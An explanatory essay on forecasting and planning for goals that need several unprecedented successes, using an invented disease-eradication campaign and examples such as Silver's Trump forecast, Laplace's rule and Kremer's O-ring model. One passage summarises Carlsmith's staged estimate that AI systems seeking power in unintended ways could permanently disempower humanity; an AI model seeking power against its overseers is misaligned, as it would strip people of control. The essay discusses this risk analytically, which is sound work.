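# Why plans that need several unprecedented successes get neglected

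## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to test it

Some goals can be reached only through several unprecedented successes. The claim is that people planning for such goals think hard about how a plan could fail and very little about how it could succeed, because the story in which everything works looks unrealistic. This claim is relevant to four fields. Psychologists study how people judge a plan's odds, project managers record how late and how costly past plans turned out, political philosophers argue about which of these goals count as feasible, and scenario planners write stories about possible futures so that organisations can prepare for them.

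An invented example makes the claim easier to handle. Suppose that a coalition wants to eradicate a disease, which means bringing the number of cases in the whole world to zero and keeping it there. The coalition needs four things:

1. A vaccine that survives weeks of tropical heat. A pharmaceutical laboratory has to invent it.
2. Surveillance in every country, so that health workers notice each new case within days. This is the job of an international health agency.
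3. Access to war zones where vaccinators cannot now go. A humanitarian organisation has to negotiate it with armies and rebels.
4. Twenty years of steady funding, which has to come from a group of donor governments.

Each of the four is an unprecedented achievement, meaning that nobody has yet done the specific thing the plan requires. Chemists may well have made other vaccines that tolerate heat, for example, but the campaign needs one against this disease.

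Joint success is the outcome in which all four achievements occur. Three of the four might save many lives but would not eradicate the disease. If vaccinators never get into the war zones, the disease survives there and spreads out again. In the example, the laboratory is responsible for the vaccine and the donors for the money, but nobody is responsible for joint success.

### The claim and the main objection to it

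A failure scenario is a step-by-step account of how things could go wrong. Anyone in the coalition could write one in an afternoon, since it needs only one part of the plan to fail. For example, an election in a donor country brings in a government that cuts the aid budget, the agency closes its rural clinics in year six, and an outbreak goes unnoticed for months.

A success scenario is a step-by-step account of how the coalition could reach its goal. It need not be a prediction. It is much harder to write than a failure scenario, because the writer has to explain how the laboratory gets its vaccine, why two armies let vaccinators through their lines, and why the donors keep their promise through five elections. Critics can attack any of these four steps, whereas the failure scenario had only one. The writer also has to take sides, because describing how vaccinators get into a war zone suggests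 who should concede what to whom. A story about budget cuts commits its writer to little more than the view that the cuts are bad.

Proponents of the claim conclude that planners drift towards work motivated by a specific failure story, such as setting up a reserve fund in case of budget cuts or buying more refrigerators to cope with the heat. Each piece of work is easy to justify by itself, but nobody has checked that the pieces add up to eradication. A success scenario forces that check. Suppose that the laboratory delivers and the negotiators get their ceasefire. Someone still has to give the injections, but the negotiators have no nurses, and the ceasefire terms may not cover the agency's staff. A list of dangers could include this gap, but proponents think that planners are more likely to notice it when they narrate the campaign from beginning to end.

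Proponents sometimes also argue that planners have to avoid every path to failure but need to find only one path to success. This proves little as a point of logic, because avoiding every way of failing is the same outcome as succeeding. The argument still has practical force, since nobody can list every way of failing, but a planner can write down one route to success and work on it. A reasonable reply is that a planner who relies on one route fails if it closes, while general-purpose work, such as training epidemiologists, helps on almost any route. Proponents can accept this and still worry that general-purpose work will be misdirected when nobody has thought about what it is for. For example, a coalition that buys ten thousand vaccine refrigerators will have little use for them once the heat-proof vaccine arrives.

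The complaint comes up in current discussions of AI strategy. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that people "can't even visualize what AI going well could look like".

An obvious and serious objection is that well-known research in psychology finds that people *overrate* long plans. According to *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993), decision makers treat their own problem as unique, neglect the statistics of the past, and forecast too optimistically because they anchor on their plans and scenarios. If this is true of the coalition, its members already overestimate their chances, and a vivid success scenario may make that worse. But the article also describes excessive caution, which arises when people weigh each risky choice alone and forget that many such risks partly cancel out. An organisation could therefore be too optimistic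 in its forecasts and still too cautious in its choices. Whether organisations neglect success scenarios for any such reason is a separate question.

### Three claims in one

The objection is hard to assess while the claim stays in one piece. It contains three:

1. Success scenarios get less attention than failure scenarios.
2. They get less attention because people misjudge them.
3. This is a mistake, and planners would do better if they gave success scenarios more attention.

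Evidence for one of these is often no evidence for the others. Measuring attention requires counting pages, meetings or staff hours. Suppose that the coalition's analysts spend nine days in ten on failure scenarios. That would show only that they divide their time unevenly. The cause might be as ordinary as success scenarios taking longer to write, or no one's salary depending on joint success.

Showing that people misjudge a campaign requires comparing their beliefs with some standard. For beliefs about the campaign's chances, the standard might be the record of similar campaigns. For beliefs about what colleagues would think of the idea, it might be what those colleagues tell an interviewer in private. To show that the misjudgement causes the neglect, a researcher would also have to correct it and see whether attention to the campaign changes.

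Whether the neglect is a mistake depends on what an extra day of planning would achieve. If no amount of planning would improve the odds of eradication or give the coalition any other useful information, then analysts are right to ignore the success scenario, even if their reasons are bad. Analysts might also judge the odds correctly and still plan too little, because each of them works for only one of the four organisations.

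The research on overrated plans seems to weaken the claim about misjudgement, but it has much less bearing on the claim about attention. A coalition can be so overconfident of success that it never works out how to achieve it.

### Base rates, and the inside and outside views

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases. The reference class is the set of cases the forecaster chooses as comparable. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, writing in McKinsey Quarterly, illustrates base rates with a guess at a stranger's height. If you know only that she is a woman from a certain city, you should guess the average for women there. If you then learn that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team, you raise your guess.

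A forecaster could treat the eradication campaign in the same way, starting from how often similar campaigns have succeeded and adjusting for whatever is special about this one. The difficulty is deciding which campaigns count as similar. There have been few attempts to eradicate a human disease. There have been many international health programmes, but most aimed at something easier. Nobody has run a campaign with this plan's four components, so a class defined by the plan's own description is empty and has no base rate. That is different from a base rate of zero, which would mean that people had tried and failed every time. "It has never been done" is true in both cases, but it is much worse for the plan's prospects if people have tried.

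According to Kahneman, the outside view gives a rough idea of where the answer lies, provided that the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. It was spectacularly accurate for a project he had worked on, but he calls this a fluke that should not count in its favour.

The outside view is an estimate from the record of similar plans, and the inside view is an estimate from the details of the plan at hand. An entry on the web forum LessWrong, *inside outside view*, gives the example of someone who can do a fifth of a project each day. Her inside-view estimate is five days. But she finished all of her earlier projects just before the deadline, and this deadline is thirty days away, so her outside-view estimate is about thirty days. For the eradication campaign, an inside-view forecast would draw on the laboratory's trial calendar, the list of countries without surveillance and the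 negotiators' contacts. An outside-view forecast would ignore these details and look up how many past campaigns finished, and when.

The LessWrong entry notes that the meaning of "outside view" may have expanded over time. The narrow meaning is the useful one for testing the claim. *From Nobel Prize to project management*, an article on forecasting for large projects, bases the outside view on "knowledge about actual performance in a reference class of comparable projects". A board member's feeling that grand plans usually flop is not an outside view in this sense, because she has not checked how comparable projects performed. Novelty does not excuse planners from making this check. The same article quotes the American Planning Association, which in 2005 encouraged planners to add reference classes to their traditional methods and considered the technique particularly beneficial for non-routine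 projects.

### Probable, plausible, feasible

The probability of eradication is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely eradication is. Plausibility is how believable a scenario seems, which can depend on the reader. An epidemiologist may find the surveillance step easy to believe and the ceasefire absurd, while a diplomat may think the opposite.

Suppose a success scenario has the vaccine arriving in year four and the armies agreeing to a truce in year nine. The probability that events follow exactly this course is close to nil, but this is a poor criticism of the scenario because any equally detailed failure scenario has the same defect. The coalition needs to know the probability of joint success by *any* route, which cannot be lower than the probability of one particular route and is usually far higher.

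Writers on scenarios rely heavily on plausibility. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, assembled a definition from the many already in circulation. By that definition, a scenario is a story set in the future that refers to external forces and should be both possible and plausible. If readers find the eradication campaign's success story hard to believe, the standard definition makes it a defective scenario, and a planner may discard it before anyone has estimated its probability. Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, also treat plausibility as a central criterion of quality, but they leave open how it relates to probability, consistency and desirability. The eradication story is plainly desirable. It is also consistent unless its steps contradict each other, for instance if vaccinators are at work behind the front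 line before the truce.

Some planners prefer plausibility because they distrust probabilities, which other methods require. In the 1970s and 1980s the oil company Shell kept probabilities out of its scenarios, on the grounds that they presuppose a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, which nobody has for the distant future. Planners who use plausibility hope that people will consider more extreme futures if they only have to find them plausible. But participants in Derbyshire's (2025) study, *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, interpreted "plausible" and "probable" in much the same way. So when a survey respondent calls eradication implausible, it may be impossible to tell whether she means implausible or improbable.

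Feasibility is different again. An influential account in political philosophy defines it as the probability of success given that the relevant people try. This is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. Consider the twenty years of funding, with made-up numbers. Suppose that the donors would succeed in keeping up the payments with probability 0.6 if they tried, but that the chance of their trying is only 0.1. Assuming that nobody funds a campaign for twenty years by accident:

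P(success) = P(try) × P(success | try) = 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06

A forecaster should report 6%. Someone who wants to know whether the funding is feasible should hear 60%.

Critics object that this account leaves out whatever stops people from trying. If the law forbids a finance ministry to promise money more than five years ahead, it seems odd to call a twenty-year promise feasible merely because the ministry would keep it if it could make it. Others tie feasibility to the resources or incentives that people have. In climate research, Jewell and Cherp (2023), in *The feasibility of climate action*, report that scholars have not agreed on how to define or assess it. Their own definition, "do-able under realistic assumptions", is sensible but of limited help when people dispute what is realistic. They also say that whoever assesses feasibility should consider the agency of the audience, which is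 a valuable requirement. If the assessment is written for donors, for example, their chance of trying is partly up to them. Despite its faults, the account in terms of trying separates the chance that people will try from the chance that they will succeed if they do. Planners easily confuse the two, and the claim about neglect is hard to test unless they are kept apart.

### Four meanings of "unrealistic"

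Suppose a member of the coalition's board reads the success scenario and calls it unrealistic. She may mean that joint success is *improbable*. Past campaigns and the state of the laboratory's research are evidence for or against this. But improbability alone does not settle whether to plan, since people reasonably prepare for improbable things when the stakes are high enough.

She may mean that eradication is *impossible*. Perhaps the disease also lives in wild animals that no one can vaccinate, so it would return to humans however well the four organisations did their work. If she is right, the coalition should stop pursuing eradication and do something else. This is the strongest claim she could be making, and it needs a specific obstacle to support it, because the lack of past success doesn't show that eradication is impossible.

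Or she may think the plan would work but is *unlikely to be tried*, because the donors will never agree to start the payments, even though they could keep them up. The right response might then be to persuade the donors. It would be a mistake to treat her remark as evidence about the vaccine.

Finally, the plan may be *embarrassing to propose*. A person who describes the end of a disease, year by year, to experienced colleagues risks looking naive. A board member who expects that reaction might avoid the topic even if she privately thinks the odds of success are quite high, and her colleagues might be doing the same. Her remark would then reflect the board's manners and give no evidence about the disease.

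These meanings can reinforce one another. If people are too embarrassed to propose the plan, the donors never have to decide on it. Twenty years later, the next board can still correctly object that no such campaign has ever succeeded.

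## Probability theory: the chance that several unprecedented achievements all happen

If the board member who called eradication unrealistic meant that it is improbable, she was making a claim about a number. The chain rule of probability gives that number from the chances of the separate steps, provided that each chance takes account of the steps before it:

P(all four) = P(vaccine) × P(surveillance | vaccine) × P(access | vaccine, surveillance) × P(funding | vaccine, surveillance, access)

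The vertical bar means "given". The rule is a theorem and holds for any four events in any order. People who argue about plans with many steps accept the rule but disagree about which probabilities to put in.

Suppose that each of the four steps has a 50% chance of success and that the steps are independent, so that success or failure at one gives no information about the others. The chance that all four succeed is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%. With ten such steps, it would be about one in a thousand.

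But the steps of a real plan often have a common cause, meaning a shared condition that makes several of them succeed or fail together. Relations between the great powers might be one. When relations are good, donors are more likely to keep paying and armies come under more pressure to let vaccinators through. Say that the coming decades are equally likely to be friendly or hostile. Every step has an 80% chance in the friendly world and a 20% chance in the hostile one, and within each world the steps are independent. Each step, taken alone, still has a 50% chance, because that is the average of 80% and 20%. Joint success is now much more likely:

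0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.21

That is more than three times the earlier figure, although no step has become easier. The chain rule gives the same answer and shows why the figure is higher. Each success is evidence that the world is friendly, which makes the next one more likely.

| Successes so far | Chance that the world is friendly | Chance that the next step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
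| 1 | 80% | 68% |
| 2 | 94% | 76% |
| 3 | 98% | 79% |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 21%. A forecaster who uses 50% in every row assumes, perhaps without noticing, that three unprecedented successes should not change her estimate for the fourth.

Dependence can also make joint success less likely. Donors might lose interest as cases fall, so that progress on the first three steps undermines the funding. Or the vaccine and the surveillance might rely on a budget that can pay for only one of them, in which case the chance of getting both is zero. If each of the four steps has a 50% chance and nothing else is known, the chance of joint success could be anything from 0 to 50%. Even with careful estimates for each step, the board needs to know how the steps affect each other to narrow that range.

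### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, used this kind of multiplication to give Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He wrote that Trump would have to survive six stages, which Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online reference entry, lists as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reproduces Silver's explanation that the 2% comes from assuming a 50% chance of survival at each stage. Multiplying six halves gives 1.6%, which rounds to 2%.

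Trump's winning the nomination does not by itself refute the forecast, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The Arbital entry has a better criticism, based on the middle of the race. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but according to the entry, prediction markets gave him 75%. That may be a little high. Political Wire's *Trump has to win on first ballot* (2016) quotes Silver as writing that bettors had Trump at about 70% in the last week of March and 56% on 1 April. All of these market figures are more than double 25%.

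Silver's 50% for the late stages makes sense only if Trump would be no stronger after winning the early primaries than he was in August. In the two-world example, Trump could have an 80% chance at each of Silver's six stages if Republican voters really want him and a 20% chance if they don't, with even odds on which is true. His chance of passing all six is then 13%, and once he has passed four, his chance of passing the other two is 64%. These inputs are invented, so it is luck that 64% falls within the range of the betting odds, but one common cause is enough to raise the chance of passing all six from 2% to more than 10%.

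In Silver's defence, the bettors of late March knew not only that Trump had passed four stages, but also by how much he had won and which rivals had quit. A forecaster in August imagining Trump passing four stages would have had to allow for him passing them only narrowly. So some of the gap between 25% and 75% may come from new information rather than a mistake in the original reasoning.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the Arbital entry, is the main critic of this way of forecasting. The multiple-stage fallacy is to list many stages and multiply probabilities that are too low or don't assume the earlier stages succeeded, which makes the result misleadingly small. According to the entry, people do this partly because even forecasters who know they should use conditional probabilities find it hard to imagine how much a run of surprises would change their minds. They also overlook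 ways to skip a stage. Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the party convention, never happened. If a majority of delegates practically settles the nomination, giving the convention its own 50% halves the estimate for no good reason.

According to the entry, a preference for middling probabilities also makes estimates too low. Suppose the coalition's laboratory has a 50% chance of producing the vaccine, and a sceptic splits this step into finding a molecule, stabilising it, passing the trials and manufacturing it. To be consistent, his four conditional estimates must multiply to 50%, so they must average about 84%. But 84% sounds rash for something nobody has done. If he gives each part 50% instead, his estimate for the vaccine falls to about 6%, though he has learned nothing about vaccines. A motivated sceptic can keep splitting the step this way until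 the estimate is as small as he likes.

### In defence of stages

Yudkowsky goes too far when he concludes that nobody should estimate probabilities this way, which he calls "a doomed methodology". His leading example is a single election, and people discuss it because the unlikely thing happened. Silver had already been misled once by a single case. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* recounts that in the previous race for the nomination, he scolded experts for being too dismissive of another outsider, Herman Cain, who dropped out a month later. Silver thought he had over-learned this lesson by the time Trump came along, and he warned against over-correcting again. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), a MetaFilter discussion thread, reports his verdict on his own forecast, which was that 2% or 5% was too low and that 10% or 15%, which would still have made Trump a clear underdog, would have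 been "entirely appropriate".

The best-known staged estimate in discussions of AI risk comes with a defence of the method. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the chance that by 2070 people lose control of AI systems that seek power, with permanently disastrous results. His argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works (65%).
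2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

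The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

He accepts that he may not have updated enough on the earlier premises, and that adding premises tends to lower the result. He also accepts that catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises are false, which makes the product of their probabilities a lower bound. But he points out that it is easy to miss how much has to happen when an argument has few premises, and that a bias in one method does not make another method better. A forecaster who estimates the overall probability directly still has to account for every necessary step, and nobody can check whether she did. Some outcomes do require many things to happen, and a low probability may be correct for them.

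As a partial check, Carlsmith redid the estimate with three premises instead of six and again got about 5%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because he deliberately made his answers consistent and says he was already used to thinking in terms of the six. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. That range is a good reason not to take the 5% very seriously, but readers can at least identify a premise they disagree with and substitute their own number.

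Several reviewers of the report gave their own probabilities for its premises. For most pairs of premises, reviewers who gave a high number to one tended to give a high number to the other. A general outlook could produce this pattern. Someone who thinks that technologies tend to advance in sudden jumps will probably expect safe systems to be hard to build and a loss of control to be hard to reverse. There were few reviewers, and a correlation between people does not prove that any one of them misjudged the links between the premises, since each could have multiplied sound conditional probabilities. But it suggests that people answer supposedly separate questions from the same few beliefs. When a forecaster supposes that an early premise has gone against her expectations, she ought to revise those beliefs too, but it is easy to revise only the one answer.

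The correlation also matters when combining several people's estimates. Suppose one reviewer of the eradication plan gives each of its four steps an 80% chance and another gives each step 20%. Averaging their estimates for each step gives 50%, and multiplying those averages gives 6.25%. Multiplying each reviewer's own estimates first and then averaging the two results gives 21%. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of the friendly and hostile worlds. If the members of a committee who are more optimistic about one step are also more optimistic about the others, averaging their estimates for each step before multiplying will therefore give a lower answer than averaging their final answers.

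Suppose the sceptical board member had given the vaccine, the surveillance and the ceasefire poor odds, and all three had succeeded. She might still see no way for the funding to last. But the campaign's planners would have been right three times where she was wrong, so she should move her estimate for the funding towards theirs, even if she could not say what she had missed.

None of this justifies a badly made staged estimate. It is sensible to keep the stages and ask at each one what the world would have to be like for all the earlier ones to have succeeded.

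### Several routes to the same goal

The coalition's four steps are one route to eradication. There may be others, such as a drug that cures carriers or a way of wiping out the insect that spreads the disease. If there are three routes, each with a 6.25% chance, and they are independent, then the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − 0.0625)³ ≈ 18%

A critic who shows that one route is improbable has therefore not shown that the goal is improbable. This matters more in some cases than in others. Some stages are necessary on nearly any route. For example, some form of surveillance seems necessary to confirm that a disease is gone. Other routes also seem to add little to Carlsmith's estimate, which he would raise by a percentage point or two to cover catastrophes from power-seeking AI that do not fit his premises.

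Arguments that list many routes can make the opposite error and overstate the chance of success. An enthusiast who thinks of ten independent ways to eradicate the disease and gives each a 10% chance gets a 65% chance that at least one works. If the true figure for each is 2%, the answer is 18%. An estimate of 10% for a route sounds modest, as 50% does for a stage, but a long enough list of routes makes almost anything look likely. Often the enthusiast gives no numbers and says only that there are many ways for it to happen, leaving the audience to assume that the combined chance is high.

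Common causes make this worse, because they make a long plan more likely to succeed than it looks and backup plans less useful than they look. In the example of the friendly and hostile worlds, imagine there are three routes of four steps each, and every route has a 21% chance, as before. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be about 50%. But they all depend on the same world, and in the hostile one all three almost certainly fail, so the true figure is 40%. Somebody who accounts for common causes when adding up routes but not when multiplying steps will be too pessimistic, and somebody who does the reverse will be too optimistic.

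### Must planners avoid every failure?

The proponents' slogan about avoiding every failure but finding one success describes success in two ways. The first half treats it as a conjunction, in which every possible failure must be avoided, and the second half treats it as a disjunction, in which only one route has to work. Both descriptions can be correct for the same campaign, and choosing between them does not change the probability of eradication. A campaign with three routes to eradication succeeds if at least one works and fails only if all three fail. Within a route that has four necessary steps, a single failed step is enough for the route to fail.

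Carlsmith's argument for an AI catastrophe has six premises, and the world avoids that particular catastrophe if any one of them turns out false. Many people who worry about AI instead think of safety as depending on a long, fragile chain of successes, and his argument shows how misleading that picture can be. His appendix restates the argument as a list of ways things could turn out fine and puts the chance of avoiding the disaster at about 95%, which is equivalent to his original estimate. A reader might well find one version more frightening than the other.

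The same plan can include steps that have to go right every year, such as funding, and steps that have to go right only once, such as finding a vaccine. Suppose the campaign can't survive a single gap in funding, and each year there is a 5% chance, independent of other years, that the donors stop paying. The chance that the money lasts for twenty years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the laboratory has a 5% chance each year of finding the vaccine, likewise independent of other years, the chance that it does so within twenty years is about 64%. Which kind of step matters more varies with the goal, depending on whether the planners can try again after a failure and whether a success lasts.

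So the slogan is no reason to prefer success scenarios to failure scenarios in general. It may still help a planner separate steps that need protection against many dangers, like the donors' promise, from steps that may go better with several different attempts, like the laboratory's work.

### A base rate with no past successes

All of these calculations need numbers for the individual steps, and for something that nobody has done there is no past frequency of success to use. The oldest answer is the rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose that people have tried something *n* times and failed each time. The rule puts the chance of success on the next attempt at:

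1 / (n + 2)

After ten failures this is 1/12, or about 8%. The rule never gives zero, however many attempts have failed. For a goal that nobody has attempted, *n* = 0 and the chance is a half.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, that the attempts are independent once *p* is fixed, and that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the first attempt. Each failure makes high values of *p* less credible. After *n* failures, the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average value of *p* under these weights is 1/(n + 2).

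In his post-mortem, Silver used this rule to argue that Trump's chances should have started at 10 to 12%. A reader's comment below Wang (2016), *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, explains that Silver counted six or eight earlier candidates he considered comparable, all of whom had lost, so the rule gives 1/8 or 1/10. Wang, who runs a rival election forecast, argued that choosing a starting probability takes judgement and that a figure like "10-12%" only looks rigorous. He also doubted that Silver would have revised the number if Trump had lost. Another commenter thought it absurd to treat Jesse Jackson, Gary Hart and Newt Gingrich as equivalent to Trump.

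The rule gives three contradictory answers for the eradication plan. Nobody has attempted this campaign, so *n* = 0 and joint success has a 50% chance. Nobody has attempted any of its four steps either, so each step also gets 50%, and if the steps are independent, joint success has a 6.25% chance. If instead a single unknown *p* governs all four steps, their successive chances are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, which multiply to 20%. Anyone using the rule has to decide whether to treat the campaign or each step as equally likely to be easy or hard, and the rule provides no basis for that choice.

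Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tries to repair Laplace's rule for a harder case, a starting estimate of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and no more expensively. He supposed that the forecaster knows how much effort has gone into AI research since 1956 and that it had not produced AGI by the end of 2020, but not how close researchers were. If each year counts as one attempt, Laplace's rule gives about a 20% chance of success by 2036. But it also implies, implausibly, that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depends on how long an attempt is assumed to last. The chance within the first ten years is 83% if an attempt lasts two years, and 99% if it lasts a month.

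His remedy is to replace the initial 50% with something more reasonable, which he calls the first-trial probability. If this is 1/N, and the forecaster is about as open to changing her mind as Laplace's rule assumes, the chance of success after *n* failures is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2. To choose N, Davidson looked at four reference classes:

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | How informative he found it |
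|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; perhaps 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic view | Most informative |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technology that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly informative |
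| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The conjectures had the best data but were the least relevant, which is a common problem with unprecedented goals. Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. When he also counted attempts by researchers' working years and by computing power, and averaged over several versions of the model, the estimate rose to 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. These are starting points that deliberately leave out evidence about what AI systems can do, which anyone forecasting AGI today would want to add.

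If the model's first-trial probability is 1/300, sixty-four years of failure lower the annual chance only to 1/364, so someone who expected any long project to take centuries should hardly be discouraged that it has not succeeded yet. On this view, the fact that nobody has ever achieved a goal is strong evidence of difficulty only for someone who thought it would be easy.

Davidson also tried a version in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own first-trial probability. This lowered the chance of success in the early decades, when it was unlikely that anyone could have finished every part. It made little difference to the estimate for 2036, because the model leaves open how many parts were already complete. The coalition, by contrast, knows that all four of its steps remain.

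A reader commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the framework on LessWrong, objected that a "first trial" of AGI is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. Davidson's answer to the mildest form of this objection is that if the forecaster starts with the chance of success over, say, the first twenty years, it hardly matters whether she divides those years into months or decades. But the definition of a trial still matters, because counting researchers' working years or computing power instead of calendar time raises his estimates by a factor of two to four.

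### Unprecedented under which description?

Choosing the past cases is the hardest part of all these methods. Any single event belongs to many classes with different success rates, and the data don't determine which class is right. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every interpretation of probability, not only those that define probability as a frequency. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case*, makes the same point about doctors who treat probabilities as degrees of belief about one patient. They still have to decide which objective facts should constrain the belief. Likewise, a board member who reports only how confident she feels has to decide which past campaigns should affect her confidence.

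Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that the reference class problem becomes more manageable when a forecaster predicts many cases at once, although purely statistical tools cannot solve it for an individual case. This is of little help to the coalition because it has only one campaign.

The choice of reference class also decides whether a goal counts as unprecedented. The Forward's *Nate Silver Says Trump More Likely Nominee Than Sanders* quotes Silver as saying that no "candidate like Donald Trump" had won a nomination in the modern era, which he dated from about 1972. That claim depends on who counts as "like" Trump and on the starting year. Morris (2016) reports that Silver's team compared Trump to Cain and to Michele Bachmann, another failed outsider. Wang relied on polls, where Trump had long looked strong, and poll front-runners had won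 nominations before.

Eradicating a particular disease is always unprecedented, because it can happen only once. Eradicating *some* human disease has a precedent in smallpox. A critic of the campaign can always add details until no past case matches, while a supporter can always remove them until the plan is just another large health programme. The description should include the details that affect how hard the task is. For example, whether other heat-proof vaccines count as a precedent depends on why heat destroys the present vaccine against this disease. The earlier vaccines are a good reference class if heat unravels a protein that chemists know how to stabilise, but they may be nearly irrelevant if it kills a living organism in the vaccine. A forecaster taking the outside view therefore has to learn the cause from the details of the plan before she can start counting cases.

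## Decision theory: how much planning an unlikely success deserves

Suppose the coalition's forecaster has settled on her past cases and puts the chance of eradication at 21%. She still can't tell the board how much planning the campaign deserves, because that depends on what the planning would change:

Net value of planning = (change in the chance of success) × (value of success) − (cost of planning)

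The formula does not include the initial chance of success. If eradication is worth $50 billion and a year of planning costs $5 million, the planning is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of eradication by more than a hundredth of a percentage point, whether that chance started at 2% or 60%. By the same reasoning, a very likely future may deserve no planning. If the campaign fails and the disease continues exactly as it does today, analysts gain little by describing that future in detail unless someone can change it.

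Planning can also show that a goal is out of reach, a benefit the formula leaves out. Suppose the coalition is about to spend $2 billion on eradication, and there is a 30% chance that wild animals carry the disease, which would make eradication impossible. A $10 million survey that settles whether they do would save $600 million on average.

Low odds still tend to make planning less worthwhile, because the chances of the separate steps multiply.

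### What improving one step is worth

If the four steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄. If the donors find a way to raise p₄, the chance of steady funding, by ten percentage points, the chance of joint success rises by 0.1 × p₁ × p₂ × p₃. The value of improving one step is therefore proportional to the product of the other steps' probabilities.

| Chance of each of the other three steps | Gain in joint success from raising the fourth by ten points |
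|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 points |
| 50% | 1.25 points |
| 70% | 3.4 points |
| 90% | 7.3 points |

The same work on funding is worth almost six times as much when the other steps each have a 90% chance of success as when they each have a 50% chance. If they each have a 10% chance, the work is worth almost nothing, and a finance ministry is sensible to spend its time on something else. So it can be rational to neglect a plan whose steps are unlikely to all succeed, even without bias or embarrassment.

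*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production with this multiplication. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. A worker's skill, *q*, is the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after her task. A *q* of 0.95 might describe a cook who ruins one dish in twenty, or one whose dishes are always 5% worse than perfect. A firm can't replace one good worker with two mediocre ones. Expected output is proportional to the product of everyone's *q*, so small differences in skill have large effects. With ten tasks, workers with a *q* of 0.95 produce about 70% more than workers with a *q* of 0.90.

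In Kremer's model, a firm with excellent people at every task but one gains the most from hiring an excellent person for the remaining task, so it outbids other firms for her. Good workers therefore end up with good colleagues. Kremer notes that McDonald's does not hire famous chefs and Maxim's does not hire teenage waiters. Unlike these firms, the coalition can't freely choose its partners. If only one agency can run surveillance in every country, an excellent laboratory has to work with that agency or give up. But the chemists can leave. If the analogy holds, the best of them will prefer projects whose other parts are already run by excellent people, which would weaken a doubtful campaign further.

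Because the probabilities multiply, judging improvements one at a time also undervalues them as a set. Suppose each of the four organisations could raise its own step from 50% to 90%. If only one does, the chance of joint success rises by 5 percentage points. A committee that reads the four proposals separately might add up these gains and expect 20 points. If all four go ahead, the chance rises from 6.3% to 65.6%, a gain of 59 points. A success scenario at least presents the four proposals to the same reader.

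Kremer assumes that workers' mistakes are independent. When the steps have a common cause, the value of improving one depends on the chance that all the others succeed together. In the earlier example of the friendly and hostile worlds, this chance is 26% for any three steps, compared with 12.5% if they were independent. Raising the fourth step's chance by ten points in both worlds therefore adds 2.6 points to the chance of joint success, rather than 1.25. The gain also depends on which world the improvement applies in. If the donors' work raises the chance of steady funding from 80% to 100% in the friendly world only, joint success gains about 5 points. If it raises the chance from 20% to 40% in the hostile world only, the gain is less than a tenth of a point, because the other steps will almost certainly fail there. Someone who wants eradication should therefore concentrate on making her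 own step work in the conditions where the other steps would also work, which may not be the conditions she thinks most likely.

The order of the steps affects how much a failure wastes. In one version of Kremer's model, workers can spot mistakes before anyone wastes more work on a spoiled product, and the most reliable people work on the last stages, where a mistake destroys the most. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt did the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. The same idea applies to the coalition's spending. Suppose the vaccine costs $1 billion and surveillance $20 billion, and each has a 50% chance of success. If the laboratory goes first and the agency spends nothing until the vaccine works, the expected bill is $11 billion. In the opposite order, it is $20.5 billion. The chance that both succeed is 25%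 either way. So a low chance of joint success need not mean a large expected loss if the cheap and doubtful steps can come first.

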